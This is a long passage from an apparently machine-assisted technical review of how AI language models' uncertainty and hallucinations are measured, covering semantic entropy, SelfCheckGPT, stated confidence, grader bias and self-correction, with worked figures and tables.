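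Voss reports that in late 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on AA-Omniscience, meaning that it gave a wrong answer to 4.2% of the questions it did not get right. This was the lowest rate of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. In November 2025, the lowest rate in the paper by Jackson and colleagues was 26%, for a model that answered just 16% of the questions correctly. Carbon gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than that model, so its lower rate isn't simply the result of answering less often.

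But part of this improvement comes from greater knowledge, and the published scores don't show how many correct answers Carbon withheld. The table gives four possible cases for 1,000 questions, using the lowest accuracy consistent with Voss's report, 45%, and the highest consistent with the leaderboard, about 65%. In two cases, Carbon would have got every declined question wrong. In the other two, it could have answered 790 of the 1,000 questions correctly, matching the most accurate model on the benchmark. The AUROC treats each answer as high confidence and each declined question as low confidence.

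| Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld | Share of right answers lost | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 23 | 0 | 0% | 0.98 |
| 450 | 23 | 340 | 43% | 0.73 |
| 650 | 15 | 0 | 0% | 0.98 |
| 650 | 15 | 140 | 18% | 0.88 |

In the second row, Carbon shows almost exactly the kind of loss that Yona and colleagues describe. In the first and third rows there is no loss, and their conjecture would be wrong for practical purposes. The leaderboard figures are compatible with either possibility. The AUROCs are also not strictly comparable with those from other benchmarks, because discrimination is easier on a test that mixes very easy questions with impossible ones.

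Taken literally, the conjecture is only that models may never perfectly separate correct answers from wrong ones, which few would dispute. The stronger claim, and the one that matters to users, is that abstaining will always mean withholding many correct answers. Carbon's results weaken that claim but don't refute it. Yona and colleagues themselves propose avoiding this loss by having the model hedge doubtful answers instead of withholding them.

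### Do the scores behave like probabilities?

Confidence scores that serve as probabilities should obey the rules of probability, and researchers can check whether they obey some of these rules without knowing the right answers. The scores for all the possible answers to a question should add up to 1. Confidence in an answer should not change when someone rephrases the question. Adding a helpful fact to the question should not make the model less confident.

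Matta and colleagues tested the last of these with two-step questions like "In which country was the director of *Psycho* born?" The easier version names the director, Alfred Hitchcock, and leaves only the second step. They had a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters answer each version 16 times, and measured its confidence as the share of answers that agreed. On 31% of the questions, confidence was lower for the easier version.

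Matta and colleagues conclude that one cannot treat current confidence estimates as coherent probabilities. There are two reasons to be careful with the 31%. First, sixteen answers give a noisy estimate. If a model would give its main answer 80% of the time, the measured share will typically miss by about 10 points, so some reversals will occur by chance. Second, the rule assumes that the model has the first step right. Someone who wrongly believes that Orson Welles directed *Psycho* can coherently be certain that the director was born in the United States and yet have no idea where Hitchcock was born.

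In the same study, Matta and colleagues also asked the model to state its confidence as a number. This method appeared more consistent, breaking the rule on only 4.9% of questions, but that was because the stated confidence was nearly always close to 100%, which leaves little room for a reversal. On SimpleQA, the stated scores had an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.83 for agreement among repeated answers. The stated scores for the different answers to one question should also have added up to 1, but they missed that total by about 5 on average.

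Repeated-answer confidence scores differed by 16 points on average between two phrasings of the same question. Xia and colleagues found much more stability, but they varied only the instruction around the question, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". They also left out methods based on repeated answers, because those methods did not fit the design of their test.

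Xia and colleagues tested whether confidence stays the same when the instruction changes (robustness), stays the same when the answer is reworded without changing its meaning (stability), and changes when the answer's meaning does (sensitivity). On the two question sets they report most fully, all ten methods scored between 0.89 and 1 for robustness and stability, where 1 is perfect, but only between 0 and 0.25 for sensitivity. The methods gave nearly the same confidence to conflicting answers, even though usually at most one could be right.

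A simulation in the same paper shows how such methods can still score reasonably well. Xia and colleagues gave each artificial question a difficulty, which set the chance that an answer would be right, and used that chance as the confidence for every answer to the question. Although this estimator does not use the answer itself, its calibration error was only 1 point and its AUROC was 0.83, near the top of the range that Yona and colleagues found in the literature.

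Whether an uncertainty score needs to reflect the specific answer, or only the question, depends on its use. Knowing that a question is hard may be enough to decide whether to answer it at all. But the score has to change with the answer if it is used to choose between two candidates or to notice that a model has drawn an unlikely one. An AUROC calculated across many questions can't show which of these tasks a method can do.

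Public leaderboards have begun to include consistency tests, such as AA-Symmetry in Artificial Analysis's index of decision-making models. It checks whether a model's decision stays consistent when the options are reordered or reworded, or the question is negated. It tests the decision, not the model's confidence, but a model whose choice depends on the order of the options is unlikely to have trustworthy confidence in that choice.

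### When the grader is wrong

Every score that compares confidence with correctness depends on how answers are graded as correct or incorrect. Researchers grade thousands of answers at a time, so they usually rely on software. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that grading mistakes can change which method appears best.

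Random grading mistakes do limited harm because they pull every AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any particular method. A bias shared by the grader and the confidence method is more harmful, because their errors then coincide and look like successful detection.

Answer length is the clearest case. Many studies have graded answers with ROUGE-L, which measures an answer's word overlap with a reference, and they often count an answer as correct if it scores above 0.5. Suppose the reference is "Charles Darwin". The answer "It was the English naturalist Charles Darwin" contains both words, but its five other words lower its score to 0.44. The wrong answer "Charles Dickens" scores higher, at 0.5.

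Suppose the confidence method multiplies the probabilities of the words, and each word has a probability of 0.9. The seven-word answer gets a confidence of 0.48, and a bare "Charles Darwin" gets 0.81. Because the grader wrongly marked the seven-word answer as incorrect, giving it low confidence raises the method's AUROC, even though the low confidence reflects only the answer's length.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with seven graders, four models and four sets of questions. The ranking of the methods changed with the grader. As a control, they also used answer length as a measure of uncertainty. Answer length was competitive with serious methods under graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but it ranked last when a language model graded the answers.

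Santilli and colleagues had four people judge each of 450 answers to find out which graders to trust. Language models agreed best with the human judges, so the researchers recommend them. But a language model judge can introduce its own shared bias. If the same model produces the confidence scores and grades the answers, its mistakes in the two roles may coincide and make the method look better than it is. A judge might also respond to a confident tone, which would favour methods that infer confidence from an answer's wording. The researchers advise checking any judge against human grades before using it on a new task. Without that check, a lead of a few hundredths of AUROC is weak evidence that one method is better.

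## Measuring uncertainty from probabilities and repeated answers

A language model computes a probability for every token it writes, and these probabilities give one estimate of its confidence as soon as the answer is finished. Another method, which takes more compute, is to ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ. Neither method needs a reference answer or an outside source of facts.

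### The probability of an answer's words

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains why token probabilities carry information about truth. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on many pages about Messi should give "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a very low one. After "John Smith is a", the probability is spread over many professions, so the sampled word is likely to be false.

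The simplest score is the probability of the whole answer, or sequence probability. Different wordings of the same claim split this probability between them, as with "Darwin" and "Charles Darwin". Entropy calculated over strings is misleading for the same reason. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's Paris" 35% of the time and "The capital of France is Paris" 25% of the time. The entropy over the three strings is 1.08 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), even though they all give the same answer.

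Sequence probability also penalises long answers. A common remedy is length normalisation, which averages the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the normalised probability is 0.9 whatever the answer's length. But an average can hide a low probability on the one word that matters. If nine tokens in a sentence have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth, a year of birth, has 0.2, the product is 0.18 but the normalised probability is 0.84. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use length normalisation but acknowledge that it has little theoretical justification.

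### Semantic entropy, step by step

Farquhar and colleagues' method measures the spread of a model's answers over meanings instead of strings. It has four steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question at a temperature of 1. Generate one more at a temperature of 0.1, which counts as the model's actual answer.
2. Put two sampled answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question.
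3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups, where *p* is the total for each group:

semantic entropy = −sum over groups of *p* ln *p*

The software uses a second language model, GPT-3.5 in the main experiments, to check whether one answer entails another. As answers to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other, so they go in the same group. The software compares each new answer with only one answer from each existing group, since all answers in a group should mean the same thing.

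Some developers do not reveal token probabilities. For their models, a discrete version of the method counts the answers in each group, so a group with seven of the ten answers gets a probability of 70%. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version works about as well as the one that uses token probabilities. The table shows the discrete version for the question "What is the capital of Australia?"

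| Ten sampled answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 Canberra, 2 Sydney, 1 Melbourne | −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.80 |
| Ten different cities | −10 × (0.1 ln 0.1) | 2.30 |
| 10 Canberra | −(1 ln 1) | 0 |
| 10 Sydney | −(1 ln 1) | 0 |

The wording of the seven Canberra answers does not affect the score. The last two rows have the same score even though one set of answers is right and the other is wrong.

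Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about the question, so in the first row it is 0.80 whether the model answers Canberra or Sydney. For confidence in a particular answer, one can use the share of sampled answers in its group, which is 70% for Canberra and 20% for Sydney.

### The first large test and later comparisons

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch confabulations, their term for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the model could give a different answer if sampled again. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

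They tested six chat models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of 400 questions each. Four sets covered trivia, general knowledge, biology and arithmetic, and the fifth came from Google searches. Some of the sets come with passages that contain the answers, but the researchers left the passages out because the models made too few errors with them.

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 over the 30 pairings of model and question set, compared with 0.69 for entropy over strings, 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true, and 0.69 for a classifier trained on the model's activations. The test counted every wrong answer, including errors that a model makes consistently, which semantic entropy cannot detect. Because semantic entropy still performed well, Farquhar and colleagues infer that confabulations made up a large share of these models' errors.

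The grouping step can also go wrong. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes just 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the software put the two answers in different groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

Farquhar and colleagues' main baselines did not include the plain sequence probability of the answer. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) criticises other studies for the same omission, because sequence probability is hard to beat on short outputs. The table gives the paper's results by output length, as prediction–rejection ratios (higher is better).

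| Output length in characters | Sequence probability | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.44 |

Sequence probability did better than semantic entropy on answers of a word or two, which leave little room for rephrasing, but semantic entropy did better from about 25 characters. The answers in Farquhar and colleagues' main test averaged 96 characters, within the range where semantic entropy scored highest on this benchmark. Differences between tasks, rather than length, may explain part of this pattern, since the benchmark's trivia answers are about four tokens long and its worked maths solutions average about 129.

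Grading by word overlap also made some early results look too good. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), every detection method performed much worse when a language model graded the answers instead.

### Checking a long passage

Two sampled biographies of the same person may agree on some claims and differ on others. Regenerating one sentence at a time doesn't help much, because the model may write about the person's family in one sample and career in the next. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each biography into separate claims. For each claim, a language model writes questions that the claim would answer. The original model answers each question three times, and the method computes the semantic entropy of those answers and the claim. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, the method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be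 true.

Manakul and colleagues introduced SelfCheckGPT, which checks a passage without generating questions. The model writes the passage, then 20 more from the same prompt at a temperature of 1. For each sentence of the first passage, a language model answers yes or no to whether each of the other 20 supports it. The sentence's score is the share of "no" answers, so a sentence that only six of the 20 passages support scores 0.7. Because each sentence has its own score, a reader can see which parts of the passage to check.

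Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Human annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences and found errors in about 73% of them. The researchers measured error detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, where random scores would get 73 out of 100. SelfCheckGPT got 93.4, the probability of the least likely token in the sentence got 87.5, and the average token probability got 83.2. The difference between the last two suggests that a single unlikely word is often a better clue to an error than the average across the sentence.

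Several other ways of comparing the passages require less computation. A small model trained to detect contradictions scored 92.5, and even a method that finds the word in each sentence that occurs least often across the samples scored 85.6. In another variant, replacing the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised the correlation between whole-passage scores and human ratings from 0.78 to 0.86, so outside evidence added information that the model's own samples lacked.

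### When agreement is a calibrated probability

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) groups a model's sampled answers by meaning and takes the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. The paper found that when 70% of a base model's answers agree, that answer is right about 70% of the time, even though nobody trained the model for this.

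Their explanation starts from the pretraining loss. Suppose that whenever the largest group has 70% of the probability, its answer is right only 60% of the time. Reducing the group's share to 60%, without changing the relative probabilities of different wordings, would lower the part of the loss that depends on this share from 0.696 to 0.673 nats. Pretraining minimises the loss, so it should make an improvement this simple. Kalai and colleagues used similar reasoning to argue that pretraining pushes δ towards zero.

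But a language model writes one token at a time, and can change the share of its answers that fall into a group only by changing the probability of each token. It must therefore be able to predict, before it writes the first token, how likely its answer is to fall into each group, though not which group is correct.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated by meaning exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss. They only partly prove the other steps, including the assumption that pretraining finds every adjustment that is easy for the model to learn. The theory still makes predictions that they could test. Base models that answer directly should be calibrated, but training on rewards or human preferences may break the calibration because it does not minimise the same loss. Writing out reasoning may also break it, because the model can't predict its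 final answer before working through the problem.

More than 650 experiments covered models with 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters, using two sets of factual questions and two of maths problems, with 50 samples per question. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the version trained only on example responses stayed fairly well calibrated, but further training on preferences made calibration much worse.

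Reasoning before answering made base models underconfident on school maths problems, because their most common answer was almost always right but made up well under 100% of the sampled answers.

Most chatbots are post-trained, and many reason before they answer, so 70% agreement among repeated answers shouldn't be taken as a 70% chance of being right without a check against graded answers. Agreement can still help rank answers. All six models in Farquhar and colleagues' main test were post-trained, and semantic entropy separated their right and wrong answers fairly well.

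### How well uncertainty tracks hallucination

Most of these tests measure whether uncertainty predicts a wrong answer. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it predicts hallucination more broadly, including any statement, true or false, that a supplied document doesn't support. The paper compares 46 methods on four tasks with three models, Mistral 7B and two versions of Llama 2. The table gives the average AUROC of three methods and of answer length as a control.

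| Method | Faithfulness to a supplied text | Short factual answers | Long factual answers | Rejecting invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Answer length | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Claim-conditioned probability addresses the problem of phrasing without drawing extra samples. At each position, it takes the ten most likely tokens and keeps those that either agree with the chosen word in meaning or contradict it. It then measures how much of the kept tokens' combined probability belongs to those that agree.

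No method worked well on every task. Agnimo and colleagues ranked the methods on each task and found that the rankings for different tasks were almost unrelated. Results also varied between models. On faithfulness, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.76 for Mistral but averaged only about 0.58 for the two Llama models.

Semantic entropy did worse than guessing on faithfulness, but this was a poor test of the method because the study compared whole responses, which averaged 194 tokens. Two long summaries rarely entail each other in full, so most samples probably ended up in groups of their own. Farquhar and colleagues split passages into claims to avoid this problem. Short answers allow a fairer comparison, and on those semantic entropy did slightly worse than sequence probability, as the earlier results by length would suggest.

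Answer length predicted unfaithful responses well, partly because a longer response has more chances to include an unsupported statement. For the larger Llama model, the share of responses with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Among responses of similar length, token count predicted hallucination little better than guessing.

The findings may not apply to current models. Agnimo and colleagues chose these three models because one of the tasks required human labels, which existed only for older models' responses. When they answered the short factual questions, all three models were wrong at least 86% of the time.

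### Errors that every sample repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how badly detection fails when a model repeats its mistake. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples were all wrong and had the same meaning. They tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, pairing correct answers first with self-consistent errors and then with inconsistent ones.

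Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost by definition. If every wrong answer has an entropy of zero, no correct answer can have a lower one, so the AUROC can't exceed 0.5 except through differences between samples. On self-consistent errors, token probabilities did little better, at 0.46 to 0.63, and asking the model whether its answer was true did somewhat better, at 0.53 to 0.75.

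Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Semantic entropy could therefore get worse at finding errors as models improve. Suppose its AUROC is 0.90 on inconsistent errors and 0.45 on self-consistent ones. Its overall AUROC would be about 0.79 for a model that makes 30 inconsistent errors and 10 self-consistent ones, but would fall to about 0.68 for a better model that makes only 10 of each, even though the method hasn't changed.

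The number of self-consistent errors depends on how one samples. Tan and colleagues used a fairly low temperature of 0.5, so some of the errors they counted would probably vary from sample to sample at a temperature of 1.

A model can even give a wrong answer with high certainty to a question it can otherwise answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. They then put a short text before each question, such as a message from a child asking for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the model now answered incorrectly. For each measure of certainty, they found the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers scored above that threshold. Semantic entropy and token probabilities both missed some of these errors. The confident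 errors recurred under a second introductory text more often than chance would explain.

Farquhar and colleagues respond to the general problem by limiting their claim to arbitrary errors. They argue that consistent errors have different causes and need different remedies. They suggest varying the wording of the question as well as the random draw. This should expose many of the errors that Simhi and colleagues found, because the model had answered the plain version of the same questions correctly. It would not expose a false answer that the model gives to every rewording. A second model can help catch those errors, since different models rarely make the same mistake.

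### Questions with several right answers

A model's answers can also vary because the question is ambiguous, even when the model knows the relevant facts. Suppose a user asks who won the World Cup in 2023. Spain won the women's football tournament, South Africa the men's rugby and Australia the men's cricket. If a model names Spain in four of ten answers and the other two countries in three each, semantic entropy is 1.09 nats. That is higher than the 0.80 in the Canberra example, where three of the ten answers were wrong, even though every answer here is correct for one of the tournaments.

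Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, and say that separating the two would improve it. A high score is still useful here, because the user may not realise that the question is ambiguous. But the system should then ask which sport the user means rather than reply "I don't know".

Adding a clarification to the question and sampling again can tell the two cases apart. If the question specifies men's rugby and the model names South Africa every time, the ambiguity caused the spread. If the answers still vary, the cause is probably missing knowledge. The BSkyB example needs a different fix, such as telling the model that judges entailment how precise a date has to be.

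### The cost of many samples

Semantic entropy requires ten extra answers for every question, plus comparisons between them. This takes nine comparisons if all ten answers have the same meaning and 45 if they all differ, with each comparison made in both directions. SelfCheckGPT requires more computation, since checking a typical eight-sentence passage against 20 samples takes 160 judgements by a language model. Manakul and colleagues describe this as a limitation and suggest the small contradiction model as a practical compromise.

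Drawing fewer samples reduces computation, and the loss in accuracy can be small. With four samples instead of 20, the correlation between SelfCheckGPT's scores and human ratings fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. But a small sample often misses less likely answers. If a model gives a different answer 20% of the time, four samples will miss it 41% of the time and ten samples will miss it 11% of the time. The safeguard that compares two answers needs less computation but is even more likely to miss such an answer.

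*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to estimate semantic entropy with less computation, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) predicts it from the model's activations. Sampling may not be worthwhile for answers of only a few words, because sequence probability did at least as well on them and requires no extra answers.

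## Asking a model how sure it is

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. This takes one extra line in the prompt and works even when the developer hides the token probabilities. However, the reply is useful only if the model can assess itself, and a common complaint is that large models are bad at self-reflection. This complaint is hard to judge because "self-reflection" can mean predicting whether one's answer is right, finding and correcting one's mistakes, or reporting one's internal states. Researchers also use "metacognition" (thinking about one's own thinking) for all three. A model may have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it might correctly give an answer a 40% chance of being right but be unable to find the mistake if the answer is wrong.

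### Three ways to ask

A prompt can ask the model for its best guess, then for the probability from 0 to 1 that the guess is right. It can instead ask for a phrase from a fixed list, from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", which researchers convert to a number. A third method shows the model a proposed answer and asks whether it is true.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used the true-or-false method to have models judge their own answers. In their format, a prompt about the capital of Australia would read: "Question: What is the capital of Australia? Proposed answer: Sydney. Is the proposed answer (A) True or (B) False? The proposed answer is:". The software then reads the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. *EpiCaR* (2026), which asks for "yes" or "no" instead, rescales the two probabilities so that they add up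 to 1:

confidence = P(true) ÷ (P(true) + P(false))

If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.24, "B" 0.56 and all other tokens 0.20, its confidence in Sydney is 0.24 ÷ 0.80, or 30%.

The meaning of the figure also depends on when the model is asked for it. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that a figure given before the model starts work estimates its chance of solving the question, while one given afterwards estimates the chance that its particular answer is right. If a model usually solves a type of problem but makes a mistake this time, it should give a high figure before answering and a low one after.

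### Early results

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested four base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on trivia, story completion, arithmetic, school mathematics and programming. Larger models were almost always better at judging their own answers. Answers that a model rated more than 50% likely to be true were more accurate than its answers overall, and this difference grew with model size.

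Without examples in the prompt, the models' scores were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. Adding 20 examples improved calibration more than discrimination. Showing a model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, mainly on questions with short answers. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models, perhaps because a model's own mistakes are the ones it rates as plausible.

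*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) studied post-trained chatbots, whose token probabilities are often overconfident. The table shows its results for GPT-4 as calibration errors in percentage points, where lower is better. SciQ contains science exam questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions.

| Source of the confidence score | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
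|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 7.8 | 21.9 | 44.5 |
| Stated number, one guess | 2.4 | 20.1 | 35.0 |
| Stated number, four guesses | 4.1 | 5.6 | 19.8 |
| Phrase, converted using a survey of 123 people | 5.1 | 14.8 | 24.1 |
| Phrase, converted using measured accuracy | 5.6 | 2.8 | 8.2 |

On all three sets, stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement. Asking for four guesses, each with a probability, helped on the two harder sets, possibly because it made the model consider alternatives. The last two rows use the same phrases from the model, so much of the error on those sets came from converting them into numbers. But fitting the conversion to measured accuracy requires graded answers.

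Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*. They tested models on eight sets of questions, mostly about reasoning and professional knowledge. The models usually stated confidence between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the average calibration error fell from 52 to 18 points, but the AUROC rose only from 0.51 to 0.63. On school maths problems, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning gave every answer 100% confidence and was right 93.6% of the time. Its calibration error was therefore only 6.4 points, but its scores could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, measuring agreement among five answers instead of asking for a number raised the AUROC on the same problems from 0.55 to 0.93.

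The two papers' results are compatible. Tian and colleagues tested factual recall and emphasised calibration, whereas Xiong and colleagues used harder reasoning tasks and found that discrimination was the bigger problem.

### What reasoning adds

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same four base models, each with about 32 billion parameters. The reasoning models did better on all three of calibration error, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning version of GLM-4 had a higher AUROC than the ordinary version (0.72 against 0.64) even though it was less accurate (57% against 64%), so its better confidence scores did not come from answering more questions correctly.

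Yoon and colleagues then removed parts of one model's reasoning and asked it for its confidence again. Removing the passage in which it discussed its confidence raised its calibration error on trivia from 4 to 6 points. Removing the passages in which it tried other answers and backtracked raised the error to 16. Considering other answers evidently helped more than reflecting on confidence. Ordinary chat models also improved when the prompt included three examples of this kind of reasoning.

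More reasoning does not always improve calibration. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with low, medium and high reasoning budgets. On a difficult science test, the extra reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On SimpleQA, where the model mostly either knows the fact or doesn't, accuracy rose slightly and calibration error rose much more. On questions the models got wrong at every budget, average stated confidence, which equals calibration error when every answer is wrong, rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude from the low to the high budget.

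### Stated confidence in 2026

Three papers report AUROCs for newer models. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) uses the multiple-choice test MMLU, *EarthRecord* (2026) uses questions about changes visible in satellite images, and *When Words Fall Short* (2026) uses mathematics problems. The table shows some of their results.

| Questions | Model | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.81 |
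| | GPT-oss-20B | 0.79 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0.65 |
| Satellite images | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.84 |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.79 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 |
| | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.70 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.69 |
| | GPT-5 mini | 0.64 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.58 |

The best of these scores are well above GPT-4's average of 0.63 in 2023 and similar to those of semantic entropy, which needs about ten extra answers per question. The comparison across years is rough because the questions differ.

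Overconfidence is still common. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents from six labs on questions whose evidence was buried in other material. The agents gave 167 wrong answers and stated a confidence above 80% for 120 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time.

Some of the newest models are underconfident. On the *EarthRecord* questions that required a calculation from recorded data, Claude Opus 5.5 had an average confidence of 71% and was right 94% of the time. GPT-6 Astra was also slightly underconfident, with 88% confidence and 95% accuracy. On questions that required a map, Gemini 3 Flash was still badly overconfident, with 91% confidence and 66% accuracy. A user therefore can't apply the same correction to every model.

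The probabilities a model states for rival answers often don't add up to 1, and they can also be too coarse to rank answers well. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that stated probabilities cluster on a few values shared by right and wrong answers, even in models trained for calibration. In *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 100% confidence on eleven of twelve factual questions, whether or not its answer was right, and 95% on the other. But on a different task in the same test, its confidence rose with its accuracy.

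### Knowing oneself or knowing the question

A model can get a good AUROC just by recognising hard questions. In the simulation by Xia and colleagues, scores based only on question difficulty reached 0.83. Kadavath and colleagues had the same concern about models they had trained to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. As a partial check, they compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining text. Each predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, which suggests a small amount of self-knowledge.

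In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) looked for the same effect in 20 models without special training, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model whether it could answer a question, usually without a supporting passage, and recorded a yes or no. They then compared models in pairs. Suppose model A says yes and model B says no on 100 questions. If both know their own abilities, there should be many more questions that only A gets right than questions that only B gets right.

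Moran and Whiting found almost no such difference after allowing for differences in the models' overall accuracy. Claude's predictions matched Gemini's results about as well as they matched Claude's own. On the factual tests, the models largely agreed on which questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. Confidence had little connection with performance once the researchers removed questions on which all the models agreed.

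Mathematics seemed to be an exception only because reasoning models solved the problem before saying whether they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, although it would still help a user. Their test is limited because a yes or no doesn't show how confident the model is, and a model has less to go on before answering than when it can inspect a finished answer. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple classifier that used features of the reasoning text, such as its wording, predicted success better than the model's own yes or no. The reasoning text apparently contained useful evidence that the model's final reply did not reflect.

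A good estimate of a question's difficulty may be enough to decide whether to trust an answer. It is less helpful for choosing which of several models should answer, because that requires knowing how their abilities differ.

### Finding and correcting mistakes

In intrinsic self-correction, a model answers a question, criticises its answer and revises it without tools, reference answers or human help. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems this way, according to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026).

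A review can do harm as well as good, because the model may replace a right answer with a wrong one. If *a* is the model's original accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers it fixes and *s* the share of right answers it spoils, then

accuracy after review = *a* + *f*(1 − *a*) − *sa*

Suppose a model reviews its own answers, fixing 30% of the wrong ones and spoiling 5% of the right ones. If it starts at 60% accuracy, the review raises it to 69%. If it starts at 90%, the review lowers it to 88.5%, because there are few errors to fix and many right answers to spoil. For the review to help, a more accurate model therefore has to spoil a much smaller share of its right answers.

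Li (2026), as summarised in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), divides self-correction into detecting an error, locating it and correcting it, and finds that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones. This may be because stronger models have already avoided the easy mistakes, so their remaining errors are harder to fix, rather than because they are worse at reviewing. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) notes that self-criticism methods are unreliable and work mostly in large models with strong reasoning. Both findings may be true, because a stronger model could fix a smaller share of its errors but also change fewer right answers to wrong ones.

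Recent models may gain little accuracy from reviewing their own answers to factual questions. When Kalai and colleagues had four leading models choose the better of their own two answers, scores rose by only one or two points per hundred questions. The experiment did not test whether the models could improve an answer by revising it.

Reviewing a model's reasoning may be more useful for detecting errors than for correcting them. Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked for a new confidence score, without letting the copy change the answer. Asking neutrally made average calibration slightly worse, but asking the copy to look for flaws usually improved it. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini became less overconfident, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident.

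A tool can make correction much easier. If a programming model runs its code against a set of tests, a failure shows that there is an error and often where it is. Correct code passes, so the model has no reason to change it. In the earlier example, the model's accuracy would rise from 90% to 93%, provided that the tests catch every error and never fail correct code. The model would be no better at repairing mistakes, but it would no longer change right answers to wrong ones. For this reason, *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* cautions that gains from outside feedback do not show that a model can recognise its own mistakes.

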